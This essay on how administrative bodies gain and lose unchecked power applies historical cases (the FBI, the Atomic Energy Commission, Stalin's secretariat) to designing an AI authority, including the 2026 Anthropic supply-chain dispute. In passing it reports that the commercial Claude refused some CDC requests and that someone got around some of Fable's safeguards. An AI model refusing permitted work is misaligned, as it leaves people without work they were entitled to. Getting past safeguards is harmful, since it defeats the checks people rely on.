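In 1976 Congress limited future FBI directors to a single ten-year term, and Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines requiring specific facts before a full domestic security investigation. The number of open investigations of this kind fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the end of 1976. A 1978 law required a judge's approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. But Congress never passed a general charter for the FBI, and later attorneys general loosened Levi's guidelines in 1983, 2002 and 2008.

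### The Atomic Energy Commission

Of the five, the Atomic Energy Commission had the strongest legal powers and the best reason for them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of nuclear weapons from the army to five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The government became the only lawful owner of plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly all the plants that could make them. Information about making nuclear weapons or fuel was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even someone outside the government. The law allowed the death penalty for passing on such secrets with intent to injure the United States.

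Congress knew that the Atomic Energy Commission was an unusual agency, so it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, an equally unusual body, to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each chamber, could draft legislation, and had a right to be kept "fully and currently informed". On paper this was better oversight than most agencies get, but the committee's members became experts and enthusiasts, and they usually pressed the Commission to build faster.

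In 1954 a new act allowed private companies to own reactors and required the Commission to license them. The Commission now had to promote the nuclear industry and protect the public from it. A reactor near Detroit showed how the two duties could conflict. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers said they lacked the information to be sure the design was safe. The Commission approved construction and did not publish their report. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission by seven votes to two. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though no one was hurt.

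The people with the least chance to object lived near the Nevada test site, where the Commission exploded about a hundred bombs above ground between 1951 and 1962. It assured them the fallout was not dangerous, and it controlled most of the measurements that could have shown otherwise. They kept the right to vote and to sue, but for years they lacked the evidence to use either effectively. In 1990 Congress apologised and began paying compensation to some of those who had developed cancer.

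Outsiders gained influence over the Atomic Energy Commission after Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. Opponents of a power station at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland sued under the act, and in 1971 a federal appeals court held that the Commission had made a mockery of it by refusing to consider environmental damage properly. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the Commission's own laboratories questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Then an oil embargo made Congress want a large agency for all kinds of energy research.

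The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 split the Commission in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, the promotion of nuclear power and the weapons plants. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, the same year Congress broke up the Joint Committee. The Environmental Protection Agency had already taken over general radiation standards in 1970. Within about seven years, lawful reorganization had divided a near monopoly among three separate institutions.

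### What separated the cases

| Body | Did it help choose its overseers? | What could it do to opponents? | Who could still act against it? | How its control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Public Safety | Yes, by appointing to other committees | Arrest them and send them for trial and execution | The Convention, once deputies dared to vote | Convention votes in July and August 1794, after an armed struggle in Paris |
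| General secretary | Yes, through provincial secretaries and congress delegates | Demote or expel them, and later kill them | The Central Committee, until about 1929 | Stalin's death in 1953 |
| Moses's authorities | No, though he had allies in the legislature | Outspend them and take their homes for public works | Mayors, governors, the legislature, Washington | Merger into a state authority in 1968 |
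| FBI under Hoover | No, though politicians feared his files | Spy on them and sabotage their careers | The president, Congress, courts, the press | Exposure from 1971, then an inquiry and new rules |
| Atomic Energy Commission | No, though its overseers shared its aims | Withhold evidence and deny security clearance | Congress, courts, other agencies | Split by statute in 1974 |

Stalin's rule was domination for nearly everyone in the Soviet Union, because they had no lawful way to contest it or end it. The Committee's rule came close, but the Convention always kept its legal right to vote the members out. Domination was partial in the three American cases. Most Americans could in principle contest what the FBI did, but a man could not contest an agent's letter to his employer if he never learned of it.

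The French and Soviet cases differ most clearly from the American ones in how much control officials had over their overseers. Moses, Hoover and the atomic commissioners charmed, frightened or persuaded legislators, but they could not choose them. In France and the Soviet Union, the supervised body influenced who supervised it and could arrest those who complained. Each power made the other more useful. A deputy who might be arrested would not question the Committee's nominees, and a congress delegate who owed his job to a secretary was unlikely to object when the police arrested someone else.

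Rival institutions mattered in every case where domination was undone, but only if they had a source of authority the dominant body did not control. The French Finance Committee had stayed independent. Rockefeller had been elected governor and could wait for Moses to threaten to resign again. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more legal power over its agency than almost any other committee in Congress, but it was a poor check because it shared the Commission's goals.

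Courts and newspapers helped late, and they needed laws or records to work with. The Supreme Court sided with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1961, when the unions had to argue from the Commission's own statute. Challengers beat the Commission in 1971 by using an environmental law that applied to every federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act, also a general law, helped outsiders challenge the FBI. Both laws gave outsiders a right that the agencies' allies in Congress had not written. The executive order behind the American AI testing programme creates no such right.

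Legal protection from dismissal is a poor predictor of how long an administrator keeps power. J. Edgar Hoover lasted 48 years without any, while a determined governor removed Robert Moses despite the strong protection in his bond contracts.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The French and Soviet bodies grew during war and revolution, in states with no settled constitution, while the other three were in the United States, a rich and long-established democracy. With only five cases, nobody can separate the effect of controlling appointments from the effect of, for example, political conditions in Moscow in 1922. The American reversals were also slow, and they did not restore the neighbourhoods, careers or lives already lost. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years, the Atomic Energy Commission for 28, and Moses's control of Triborough for 34.

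### How far the atomic case applies to AI

Of the five, the Atomic Energy Commission is the most like an AI authority, because Congress created it out of fear of a new technology with both military and civilian uses. CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force have almost the same conflict between promotion and safety as the Commission had. CAISSI sits in a department that exists largely to help American business, and the Super Intelligence Force has to promote AI and report on its risks. Congress took twenty years after the 1954 act to separate those duties for nuclear power. Separating them for AI would be easier before an industry, a group of officials and a congressional committee have grown used to the combination.

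The case for secrecy applies partly to AI, since some AI test results are dangerous to publish, as some bomb designs were. The Commission's record suggests that drafters could distinguish details of how to cause harm, which may need to stay secret, from measurements of the harm people are exposed to, which usually do not. Telling Nevada residents how much fallout had landed on their farms did not require telling them how a bomb worked.

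An AI authority would not have the monopoly the Commission had. The Commission owned the fuel, ran the laboratories and had to persuade companies to enter the business, whereas private companies built the leading AI models with their own money. A weak AI authority is therefore more likely to depend on the industry than the Commission was, and a strong one would have to take control from firms with the money to resist.

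Plutonium is also much easier to control than software. Making it takes a large plant, inspectors can weigh it, and nobody can copy it. The specialised chips used for training are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. An AI authority also could not start from secrecy as the Commission did. Nuclear weapons research was secret from the Manhattan Project onwards, whereas researchers in many countries have published the basic methods of AI for decades. A rule that made new AI research secret as soon as it was created would have to silence researchers who are used to sharing their work, so they would notice the change.

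The most awkward difference between nuclear power and AI may be speed. A nuclear power station took years to plan and build, which left time for hearings and lawsuits, but AI developers release new models every few months. If a court case about an AI model took as long as the one over the Detroit reactor, about five years from permit to final judgment, it would end long after the model had been replaced.

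The break-up of 1974 also left a gap in oversight. Civilian reactors got an outside regulator, but the energy department and its predecessor continued to run the nuclear weapons plants under the same secrecy as before, and largely policed themselves. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of those plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. A civilian AI authority without access to military systems would leave the same gap.

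## Who ends up in command of an AI authority

The officials J. Edgar Hoover and Robert Moses outlasted most of the politicians above them. An AI authority might produce a similar official, but its power could also pass to a head of government or to the companies it regulates. Designers need to know which is most likely, because the safeguards differ. Protecting an agency's head from dismissal makes it harder for a president to misuse the agency, but it also makes it harder to remove a head who misuses it.

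### The president's power to dismiss regulators

For most of the last century, American law limited presidents' power to remove the heads of independent commissions. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 with five members on seven-year terms, whom a president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner over policy disagreements. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities but did not accuse them of misconduct, and Slaughter sued to challenge her dismissal.

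In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who answers to the voters for how officials use it, and that a president cannot fairly answer for officials he cannot dismiss. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the Federal Trade Commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the commission now enforces some 80 statutes, makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that all of this is executive power.

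Any strong AI authority would fall under the same rule. The Court's test, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), is whether an agency carries out an instruction from Congress "against private parties". An authority that could block a model or fine its developer would plainly meet that test. In the earlier example of drift, a president who could replace an agency's head could move policy to where he preferred it without a new law. A president can probably now do this at most federal regulators.

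People still disagree about whether greater presidential control over agencies is a loss. Slaughter told NPR that independence lets commissioners decide cases on the facts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, countered that no agency was ever truly independent, since every agency must belong to one of the three branches. The Court did not decide how far the president's power extends below agency heads. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

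The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court let her stay while her case continued. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that five justices relied on a long national tradition of protecting central banks from politics. They held that a governor must receive notice and a chance to respond before removal, but did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissing Cook.

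Congress could not use this exception to shelter an AI regulator. The majority said that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve powers "attenuated from monetary policy", according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS*. American law now largely confines Paul Tucker's model of an insulated agency to central banking, where the model originated.

Congress can still make an agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. In a five-member AI commission with at most three members from one party, for example, Congress could require four votes to block a model. The president's party could not then act on its own to block a disfavoured company's model. Dismissing the other two members would not help the president, because the remaining three would be one vote short and replacements would need the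 Senate's consent. But the rule would protect the public less well than it protected developers, because a president who wanted no AI regulation could dismiss those two members and leave the commission unable to block anything.

Taking powers back from an agency would be harder. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, expected a president to veto a law that did so, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact it.

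### How elected leaders weaken democracies

Research on democratic decline gives reason to worry about this much presidential control. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo found that open coups and blatant election fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. It had become more common for elected leaders to weaken courts, newspapers and other checks one at a time, usually by legal means. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg (2019) counted 217 periods since 1900 in which a country became less democratic. In the wave that began in the 1990s, about 70% involved gradual erosion under leaders who had taken office lawfully.

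V-Dem, the research project that supplied their data, has since found that the decline is continuing. Its 2025 report listed 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2024. Of those, 27 were democracies when their decline began, and only nine still were.

These researchers were not looking for agencies that dominate people while elections stay free, so their data cannot show that such agencies are rare. But the data suggest that leaders use agencies more often than agencies replace leaders. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party set up a Media Council in 2010 and filled all five seats with its own nominees, whose nine-year terms were long enough to outlast the next two elections.

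### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

Two disputes between the American government and Anthropic in 2026 are the closest available evidence on who would command an AI authority. In both, officials used powers they already had.

In July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade the department to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked that autumn to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

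On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards military needs, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and in early March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

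The government had reasons apart from any grudge. Nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do, and its supplier trains each new version, so a commander might find mid-operation that the model refuses an instruction. The government cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hegseth also told Anthropic that his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. When an appeals court refused in April to suspend one of the designations, the acting attorney general called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

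Anthropic had to sue in two courts because it was challenging two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Before the dispute, the department's own security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

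The other case went to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit), which had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military technology during a war with Iran. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one.

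The statute before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 statute before the D.C. Circuit concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation requires no bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Restrictions that Anthropic had openly trained into Claude could therefore count as manipulation. Katsas also found that the designation resulted from the failed contract talks, not the company's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

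The two courts disagreed about motive, which affects what the episode shows. It was an executive takeover if Lin is right that a president and his appointee used a procurement power to punish a critic. If Katsas is right, the department removed a supplier it could not rely on, although by an unusually harsh method. Lin's account fits the department's behaviour better. The department kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and by August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Officials who believed the company might sabotage them would have had little reason to do either.

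The courts narrowed the original ban but did not end it. The surviving designation removes Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, whereas Hegseth's February directive also covered contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Katsas's reading could also apply to companies outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk.

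On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by early December.

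### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went off the market in June 2026 under a different body of law. American controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access to the technology inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from most of the general law that companies use to challenge agencies in court.

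The text of the Fable restriction was not published, so outsiders could not check which of these provisions officials had used. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that, by some accounts, Anthropic also had to suspend its own use of the model because some of its employees were not "U.S. persons".

Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic itself had warned about what Mythos could do, and somebody had now found a way around some of the safeguards on Fable, the commercial version of Mythos. An official who took those warnings seriously would want the model offline quickly.

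Critics doubted the danger was unique to this model. Anthropic said a rival's publicly available model could find the same flaws when given the same request. Ball pointed out that David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, had praised OpenAI weeks earlier for widely releasing GPT-5.5, which Sacks considered about as capable as Mythos. If Sacks and Anthropic were right, the controls removed one company's product without removing the danger.

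Executive Order 14409 did not prevent any of this, because its disclaimer of mandatory licensing covered only its own section on testing, and officials used a separate power over exports. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July, after the federal government had signed off. For that model, the effect was much like the advance clearance the order had disclaimed.

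| Legal power | What it normally covers | What officials did with it in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August |
| Supply chain security act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Sabotage or other manipulation by any person | Designated Anthropic and ordered Claude's removal within 180 days | D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September; rehearing request pending |
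| Defense Production Act | Directing industry to meet military needs | Hegseth threatened to compel supply | He pursued the designation instead |
| Export controls | Transfers of technology abroad or to foreigners | Barred non-U.S. persons from Fable and Mythos | Wider access in July, after government approval |

Officials used these powers against one company and followed no published test, so the powers did not amount to a licensing system. But they were enough to let officials decide who could use that company's models.

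The supply-chain dispute is better evidence of presidential command than the Fable case. Trump announced the decision himself, and it overrode the judgement of the security officials who had cleared Anthropic. In the Fable case, Ball could not tell which officials had made the decision. Both cases involved departments whose heads a president could always dismiss, so neither shows how an agency head protected from dismissal would have behaved.

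### Supporting oversight and objecting to its abuse

The supply-chain dispute embarrassed some supporters of AI regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. In a podcast recorded before either court's final ruling, Wiblin (2026) admitted that he had called for government oversight for years but denied being a hypocrite. He compared himself to someone who supports a law letting a fire chief close streets for public safety, but who can still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers.

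Wiblin also answered an objection from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril. Luckey argued that elected leaders should control the military, and that a supplier who forbids certain uses takes some of that control away from them. Wiblin accepted this as a possible reason to end the contract and find another supplier, but objected to the attempt to ruin a company for refusing the government's terms. He also thought a far-sighted secretary might welcome a supplier's restrictions as a check on a less scrupulous successor.

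His reply to Andreessen rebuts the charge of hypocrisy, but it leaves open the practical question of how likely officials are to abuse the power. Before giving a fire chief power over the streets, a council should estimate how likely its chiefs are to take bribes. Supporters of a strong AI authority should likewise judge the proposal by how a future president might use that authority, as well as by how they would use it themselves.

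### The companies

Capture, or control of a regulator by the firms it regulates, is easy to allege but hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), say a critic should identify the public interest, show that regulation moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry caused the change on purpose. A weak AI law alone does not prove capture, because legislators may have sincerely preferred one.

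The best evidence on how companies influence AI policy comes from Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 17 experts on the subject. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which subjects policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. These interviews show where informed people think influence occurs, but they do not measure how much it changes the law.

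There is more direct evidence of attempts to influence AI policy. The research group OpenSecrets counted 648 organisations that lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to European officials the previous year that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. Legislators did not put such models in the high-risk class, but the final AI Act gave their developers separate duties, so OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. It is also unclear whether legislators would have acted differently without OpenAI's arguments.

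The disputes of 2026 do not fit a simple account of capture, because a government under the industry's control would be unlikely to take a leading developer's main product off the market. The government could still favour some companies over others. According to Wiblin, the Department of War accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic a month earlier. Yet OpenAI and Microsoft supported Anthropic's challenge to the designation, perhaps because they saw that officials could use the same power against them.

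The companies gained more room to supervise themselves on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it.

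Letting companies arrange their own audits creates a familiar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. It also barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, but the accord has no comparable law behind it.

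In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the Biden White House, and their record suggests what to expect from later promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was about 50% overall and 17% for protecting their models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not know that. An audit should let them check.

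The accord could still be useful, because an auditor may find a fault that a company then fixes, and Congress could later make the audits mandatory. For now, a company that receives a bad report can release its model anyway. The accord also gives Trump a chance to influence developers informally, and Congress has not defined what his overseer may ask for.

### An alternative outside government

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concluded from *Slaughter* that Congress should not create an AI regulator. In every design he considered, final authority would rest with an official whom the president could dismiss. The designs included the cabinet agency that Senator Sanders wants, Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block models, and a Treasury plan for an industry body that would report to a Treasury official. In September, Trump said that AI needs no guardrail except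 a strong and smart president, which Gadinis took as a warning about who would control any such body.

Gadinis does not trust companies to check themselves either. They already have many internal procedures, such as Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But nobody independent checks that companies follow these procedures, and OpenAI's nonprofit board failed when it tried to control its chief executive. Gadinis would have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check whether each company meets them.

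His model is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write accounting standards, and the profession controlled it for a quarter of a century. The American securities regulator then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but they have no other power over it. More than 140 countries or territories now require the board's standards.

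This design would protect the people who write AI standards from dismissal by a president and make them less dependent on companies for their salaries. But the standards would still depend on government for enforcement. American companies, for example, follow accounting standards because securities law requires them to, and the commissioners who enforce that law are probably no longer protected from removal. A president who disliked an AI standard could press the enforcing agency to stop recognising it.

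Independent standard-setters can also give way to political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments threatened to override one of the International Accounting Standards Board's rules on valuing banks' assets. The board changed the rule within days and skipped its usual public consultation. An AI standards board would face similar pressure whenever a standard threatened to delay an important national product. Such a board also could not act fast enough against a dangerous model already on the market, so some public official would still need an emergency power.

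### Independence from rulers and from voters

Independence slows down any elected leader, whatever that leader wants to do with the agency. If a board has five members who serve ten-year terms, with one seat falling vacant every two years, a new president fills two seats in a four-year term and cannot replace a majority before a second term. This delay is good protection against a president who wants to punish a critic, but it also obstructs a president whom voters elected because the board had been approving dangerous models or blocking useful ones without good reason. In Hungary, long terms protected Orbán's nominees from whoever might win the next election.

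Roberts was therefore right that removal protection weakens the link between voters and regulators. But the link works well only if voters know what regulators are doing and can vote on it. A presidential election covers many other issues, and voters could not judge the Fable decision without knowing who had made it.

Officials are more likely to hold power themselves in the European Union than in Washington. The AI Office is part of the European Commission. National governments nominate the Commission's members for five-year terms, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, with at least two-thirds of the votes cast. No single head of government can order the Office to withdraw a rival company's model. Voters also cannot directly replace the people who make the Office's decisions, so its critics have to rely more on courts and legislators.

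American law now favours the arrangement that followed from Tucker's tests, in which independent testers publish their findings and a politician decides whether to block a model. *Slaughter* leaves room for removal protection in bodies with no executive power. An office that tested only the models developers chose to submit and published its findings might qualify, although no court has decided this. Congress could also place the office in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and whose head the president cannot dismiss. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so an official under the president, rather than the testers, would have to block a model.

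Such an office would rely on companies to submit their models, unless an executive agency could order them to. It would also be of little use if all its results were classified. But if such an office had examined Fable in June and published a summary of how serious the flaw was, Anthropic, judges and voters could have compared its findings with the government's reasons.

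## Whether AI removes the old limits on administration

Presidents, agency heads and companies depend on other people to carry out their orders. This has limited administrations in four practical ways, whatever the law allowed: watching people costs money, applying rules takes a large staff, some of that staff will refuse orders or leak them, and files take time to read. AI may weaken all four limits in any administrative body that uses it, including those that don't regulate AI.

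### The cost of watching people

Dwarkesh Patel estimated that having AI look at the footage from every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Tokens are the small units of data that an AI model processes. Each camera would supply 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, at a cost of $315. For all 100 million cameras, that comes to $31.5 billion, which Patel rounded down.

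Human guards would cost far more. If each guard could watch 20 screens at once and worked 2,000 hours a year, watching every camera around the clock would take about 22 million guards, more than seven times the federal workforce.

Two other prices give a rough check on Patel's. The technologist Simon Willison calculated that Google's Gemini model could analyse the 68,000 images in his photo library for $1.68. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, who reported that figure, put the cost of analysing streamed video at roughly ten cents an hour.

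| Price used | Cost per camera per year | Cost for 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's token price, one frame every ten seconds | $315 | $32 billion |
| Willison's price per photo, at the same frame rate | $78 | $8 billion |
| Stanley's price per hour of video | $876 | $88 billion |

Patel's result lies between the other two, so its order of magnitude is reasonable. His number of cameras is also plausible, since ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts 148 million in North America in 2030.

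But Patel counted only the fee for running the model. The Next Web's *Why video is the first frontier* points out that video is also costly to move and process at scale. One frame every ten seconds would miss a lot, since a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 130 metres between frames. One frame a second would cost $315 billion. People would also have to check the results. Software that wrongly flagged one frame in a million would raise about 315 million false alarms a year, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 13,000 full-time staff.

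The government would also need access to the footage, much of which belongs to shops, offices and households. Some police forces already have partial access through Fusus, a company whose equipment connects to public and private cameras and adds AI to them, according to 404 Media. Amodei notes that American agencies can also buy other data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, a loophole he wants Congress to close.

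Patel expected the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut his estimated bill to about $300 million in two years. Storage, transmission and human checking would probably become cheaper more slowly. But a government could frighten people by watching only some of its cameras. At Patel's price, a city could analyse footage from 1,000 cameras around its main squares and government buildings for $315,000 a year, roughly what it pays a few police officers.

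### The number of staff

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the main limit on American presidents has always been practical. He is a law professor who learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he worked in the Justice Department. Its nearly three million employees make more decisions than one person can follow, and they can delay an instruction or quietly misinterpret it. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

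Rozenshtein expects AI to give presidents the control they have lacked. Staff could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have it check every memo and recommendation against the president's likely wishes. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could supply an opinion on the rest, from wetland permits to organic food labels. In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents legal control over most regulators, and such a model would make that control easier to use.

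Rozenshtein's main evidence comes from 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. It later asked employees to list their week's accomplishments and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that similar software could rate employees' loyalty. It probably could, but he gives no evidence that anyone has used it that way. Officials might also learn which phrases earned high ratings and put them in every memo, much as job applicants write for software that screens their applications.

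Enforcing the law with software instead of staff could also make it stricter. Legislators often set high penalties because they expect officials to pursue only serious cases. If the fine is $1,000 and officials catch one violation in 50, a violation costs $20 on average. Software that caught every violation would raise that to $1,000 without a vote in the legislature. Rozenshtein accepts that this might be more consistent and accurate than human enforcement. The legislature could lower the fine, but until it did, the agency would have gained a great deal of power by buying software.

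*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from staff to citizens. States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Some governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would behave similarly. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, which weakens the comparison, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. The tax argument is also still conjecture in the United States, where individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

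### Refusals and leaks

A large staff also contains many people who might object. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, the American military's system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. If a team were doing something unlawful and each member had a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 86% for a team of 2,000 and 2% for a team of 20. A government could also choose 20 loyal people more easily than 2,000.

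Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about soldiers and police. A government that mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a mutiny, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire. Automated forces would remove both constraints. Amodei shares this concern about drones and suggests that a court or legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons that act unlawfully. He would also ban their use inside the United States.

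Human refusal has been an unreliable protection, though. FBI agents sent COINTELPRO's anonymous letters for 15 years, and only a burglary by outsiders exposed them. Because this check often failed, weakening it with AI is a smaller loss than people sometimes suggest. But the check may be most valuable in rare cases, such as an order to fire on a crowd.

Companies that supply AI can also refuse, as Anthropic did. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, within hours of the supply-chain designation OpenAI had agreed in principle to replace it. OpenAI's chief executive said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) argues that the test of OpenAI's deal will be its technical safeguards and monitoring rather than the contract's wording. It also proposes that developers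 track mass surveillance as a risk the way they track cyberattacks and biological weapons.

One company's refusal to supply a system has little effect if another company will supply it. If five companies could supply the system and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 33% of the time. A government can also use a model that anyone may download, as one did with Llama 2, and Meta had no way to stop it.

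Developers could train AI models to refuse unlawful orders, an idea researchers call "law-following AI". Rozenshtein mentions this idea but notes that nobody has settled how to teach a model what following the law means. Such training would also move the decision to refuse from thousands of officials to whoever trains the model.

### The Chancellor Trap

Rozenshtein thinks AI will strengthen the person at the top. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, expects that person to keep the title while the people and software that prepare the paperwork gain much of the power. Weber described the advantage that officials gain from knowledge, and Niu worries that AI could extend it to anyone who controls how an office finds documents, drafts decisions and measures success.

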